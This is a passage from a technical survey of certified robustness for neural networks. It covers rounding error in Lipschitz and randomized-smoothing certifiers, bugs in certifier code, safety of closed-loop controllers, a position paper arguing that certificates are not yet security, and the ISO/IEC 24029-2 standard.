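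The method computes the error bounds one layer at a time. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by at most slightly more than its Lipschitz constant, and it adds new rounding error proportional to the size of the numbers it handles. The method also checks that no number can grow too large for the computer to represent.

Before release, a developer can tighten these bounds by running the network in double precision as well and measuring how far the two results differ. The table gives the share of test inputs that each network classifies correctly and the method certifies:

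| Data | Radius | Assuming exact arithmetic | Worst-case rounding | Rounding bounds tightened by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST-ByClass) | 0.3 | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Particle collisions (HIGGS) | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

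The letter network has the same architecture as the photograph network but loses less than one percentage point, because its inputs are shorter relative to the certified radius. A photograph's Euclidean length is about 207 times that radius, compared with 35 times for a letter, and longer inputs mean larger numbers to round. The check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input. The check correctly certifies nothing on the tampered networks, but it also certifies nothing in half precision because its error bounds are too large.

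Rounding also weakens uniform guarantees. If the rounding error is at most E at every input in the domain, the program's outputs at two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them, plus 2E. For a controller with L = 2 and E = 0.001, a sensor error of 0.01 can shift the command by up to 0.022 instead of 0.02. This error bound must hold across the whole domain, including its largest inputs, whereas a pointwise certificate needs one only near its own input.

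### Faults in the certifier

The certifier is also a program and can have bugs. Tobler and colleagues found three in the code that Leino and colleagues published. Two of them can make the computed Lipschitz constant too small. Since every input shares that constant, either bug can invalidate all the pointwise certificates and any uniform guarantee based on them.

One of these faults comes from adding a billionth to a vector's length to avoid dividing by zero, which distorts the result when the weights are small enough. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an ordinary digit classifier and doubled those in the next, which leaves its scores essentially unchanged. The certifier then counted 98.42% of test images as correctly classified and certified at radius 1.58, but an attack found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

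The third fault is that the code's check on each input certifies the input at any radius if all its scores are equal, although its true margin is zero. Ordinary data rarely produce equal scores, but an attacker who knows the weights can search for such an input. If a system abstains on uncertified inputs, its global guarantee requires every certificate to be correct, so one false certificate breaks it.

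Even without these faults, the usual way of estimating a layer's constant is unsafe because it approaches the true value from below. For example, a layer that doubles one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged has a constant of 2. Starting from a vector with equal coordinates, the usual method gives 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997 in successive steps. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which repeatedly multiplies the layer's matrix by its own transpose. It approaches the true value from above, so it is safe to stop at any step. For the same layer, it gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001.

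One certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. It certifies each output in about 8 milliseconds, but computing the constants it uses in exact fractions took 17 minutes for the digit network and 19 hours for the photograph network. Murray's version uses double precision for the slowest step and tracks the rounding error, which cuts the 19 hours to about 20 seconds. A proof assistant checked Murray's theorems, but not the Python program that applies them.

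The verified certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 36.0%, compared with the 78.1% that Tobler and colleagues cite as the best result at the same radius from more advanced networks with unverified certifiers. Developers therefore have to choose between the highest certified accuracy and the most thoroughly checked certificates.

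### Noise that reveals where it started

Randomized smoothing relies on noisy copies of two nearby inputs being hard to tell apart. Voráček and Hein (2022) show in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that rounding can make them distinguishable. When a computer adds noise to a number *a*, it drops some of the last digits, and the remaining digits help identify *a*.

In one example, the input is a single number. The base classifier subtracts *a* = 210/255 from the input, adds *a* back, and answers "yes" if the rounded result exactly equals the input. Noisy copies of *a* nearly always pass this test, but only 46% of noisy copies of 0 do. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing certifies the label "yes" for every input within 1.26 of *a*. But the smoothed label at 0, which is 0.82 from *a*, is "no".

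Smoothing derives its pointwise radii from a uniform bound on how fast the vote can change for any base classifier, and that bound fails when the noise is rounded. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that smoothing certifies at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, although every photograph has an adversarial example within distance 1. They warn that a company with a leaked test set could use such a classifier on the test images and an ordinary network on everything else.

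Their remedy removes the revealing digits by rounding each noisy pixel to a whole brightness level before passing it to the classifier. They draw the rounded values directly from a table of precisely computed probabilities. If all images share the same noise, this increases the time per image on CIFAR-10 from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds, but one unlucky draw could then invalidate many certificates at once. With σ = 0.5, the method certifies 50.2% of images at radius 0.5 with or without the remedy. Voráček and Hein found no substantial difference on any ordinary network they tested, so the remedy mainly protects against deliberate fraud.

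### Rounding and other errors in a closed loop

In a closed loop, errors enter through the sensor, the network's arithmetic and the actuator. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) prove in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* that a system stays safe for unlimited time if these errors stay within known bounds.

A robot driving towards a wall shows how a provably safe controller can fail in deployment. At distance p from the wall, the robot may choose any forward speed v with vT ≤ p, where T is the longest time between speed updates. This rule is provably safe in exact arithmetic, since the robot can't pass the wall before its next update. But at the wall the only permitted speed is zero, so the slightest forward error causes a collision. Braking earlier doesn't help, because small errors can still carry the robot to the wall.

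The rule has no margin at that one state, which is enough to break a guarantee that must hold forever. If the robot's speed can be wrong by up to δ, it must choose v no greater than p/T − δ. This limit is negative close to the wall, so the robot must be able to reverse. With T = 1 second and δ = 0.25 metres per second, a robot 0.1 metres from the wall has to reverse at 0.15 metres per second or faster. At exactly 0.15 metres per second, the worst error brings it to the wall but no further.

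Teuber and colleagues' method has three stages:

1. They check the rules. For every state and sensor error, some permitted action must stay safe under every error that can follow.
2. They verify that every action the network chooses is safe under those errors.
3. A separate tool generates code whose rounding error is provably within the bound.

A proven error tolerance also allows faster code. The robot's controller tolerates an error of 0.25, so numbers of at most 17 bits are enough, and the code runs in 30 machine cycles, compared with 68 for a 32-bit version.

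Earlier work had proved a set of rules for adaptive cruise control safe, but the rules failed the first stage because they relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. After Teuber and colleagues revised the rules, a network with 256 ReLUs passed. Verification took 9.3 minutes when it allowed for errors in the acceleration command and 2 minutes when it did not. Two networks that help aircraft avoid collisions also passed. The robot example included sensor errors, but the cruise-control and aircraft proofs covered only errors in the output.

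Rounding can still flip a discrete action close to a decision boundary, but the closed loop stays safe if both actions are safe there.

### Stable answers and right answers

Murray's results show how often a certified answer can be wrong. In exact arithmetic, the particle-collision network gets certificates for 82.9% of test inputs, but only 62.7% are both certified and correct, so about a quarter of its certified answers are wrong. The share is 22% for the photograph network and 0.4% for the digit network. The certificates are equally valid in all three cases, so a user also needs to know how accurate the certified answers are.

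The gap between the certified property and what the designer wants is smaller for a controller if the proof is about the outcome. The designer wants a car that never hits the vehicle ahead, and a proof can establish exactly that for a model of the car. A proof that the car's commands change little when its inputs change slightly could also hold for a car that always steers off the road. Even with a proof about the outcome, the real car may not behave like the model.

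A failed robustness check can also be misleading, because an image between two classes may reasonably get either label. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues examined counterexamples that α,β-CROWN had found. In one, the verifier had altered a 0 until it also looked like a 6, and the network classified it as a 6. They judged the network's label defensible in 79 of 695 counterexamples for one digit network and 35 of 615 for one photograph network. Most of the other counterexamples were real mistakes.

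A looser test allowed the digit network to return any label that about a third of a panel of other networks gave the original image. The number of images verified at radius 0.03 rose only from 294 to 307. Ambiguous images therefore explain few of this network's failures.

### The argument that certificates are not yet security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure and may do harm by creating false confidence. Their central point is that a certificate does not show whether someone has already tampered with the input, so an adversarial example can get a certificate for its wrong label. They describe a useless classifier that gives every input the same label with probability 0.75. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 would certify it everywhere at radius 0.34.

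Defenders can reply that a run-time certificate was meant to ensure that an attacker limited to changes of size ε can't alter the answer, not to detect attacks. Cullen and colleagues accept that it does ensure this. An accuracy test would also expose the constant classifier immediately. The disagreement is over the assumption that the attacker is limited to ε, which no certificate can prove. That assumption is reasonable where a sensor's specification limits the error, but often not for files that strangers upload.

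Cullen and colleagues also warn that certified radii help attackers by showing them where not to search, and they recommend giving radii only to trusted users. Withholding the radii only partly solves the problem, because a system that abstains still reveals whether an input passed. The problem is specific to pointwise radii, since a uniform radius doesn't show which inputs are weak.

An attacker may also make changes that the norm measures poorly. A Euclidean radius of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 photograph, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, guarantees a radius of only 0.5/√3,072 = 0.009 in the maximum norm, or about two brightness levels. The problem is worse for rotations and shifts. Moving a white stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall sideways by one pixel switches 40 pixels between black and white, a Euclidean distance of 6.3. The certified radius for digits is typically 0.3. Lighting changes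 cause the same problem because they alter every pixel at once.

The defenders respond by certifying the relevant change directly. A single number describes an even change in brightness, so a verifier only has to search along a line. Rotations are harder, and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's global guarantee for a one-degree rotation covered no image in the data set. The objection therefore applies to uniform guarantees as much as to pointwise ones.

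Other complaints are practical. A radius of 2 means little to users who don't know whether other classes lie within that distance. The verification competition doesn't compare bound propagation with smoothing or Lipschitz networks, and most published results use the same few image collections. Research code is rarely fit for deployment, though Tobler et al. and Murray have begun to address this. Developers still have little information to help them choose between methods.

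Cullen and colleagues fear that this will lead to "security theater", in which users see the word "guarantee" and neglect other protections. They consider the reply that partial protection is better than none, and they agree that certificates can improve security, but they worry about how people will react. They support this worry with an analogy to privacy guarantees, not a study of users. The fear is plausible, but it is a reason to state the radius, norm and accuracy with every certificate rather than to give up certificates.

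### What the international standard covers

In August 2023 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published standard 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, which sets out how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that neural networks are robust. Its chapter on assessment starts with the notion of a domain and then gives a property and a criterion for each of four topics: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability.

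Developers can prove either stability or sensitivity at a single input or over a whole operating domain. A proof of stability around 1,000 test images supports a much narrower claim than a proof over every flight condition an aircraft may meet. A developer who cites the standard should therefore state which inputs the proof covers and whether it applies to the exact mathematical function or to the deployed program.
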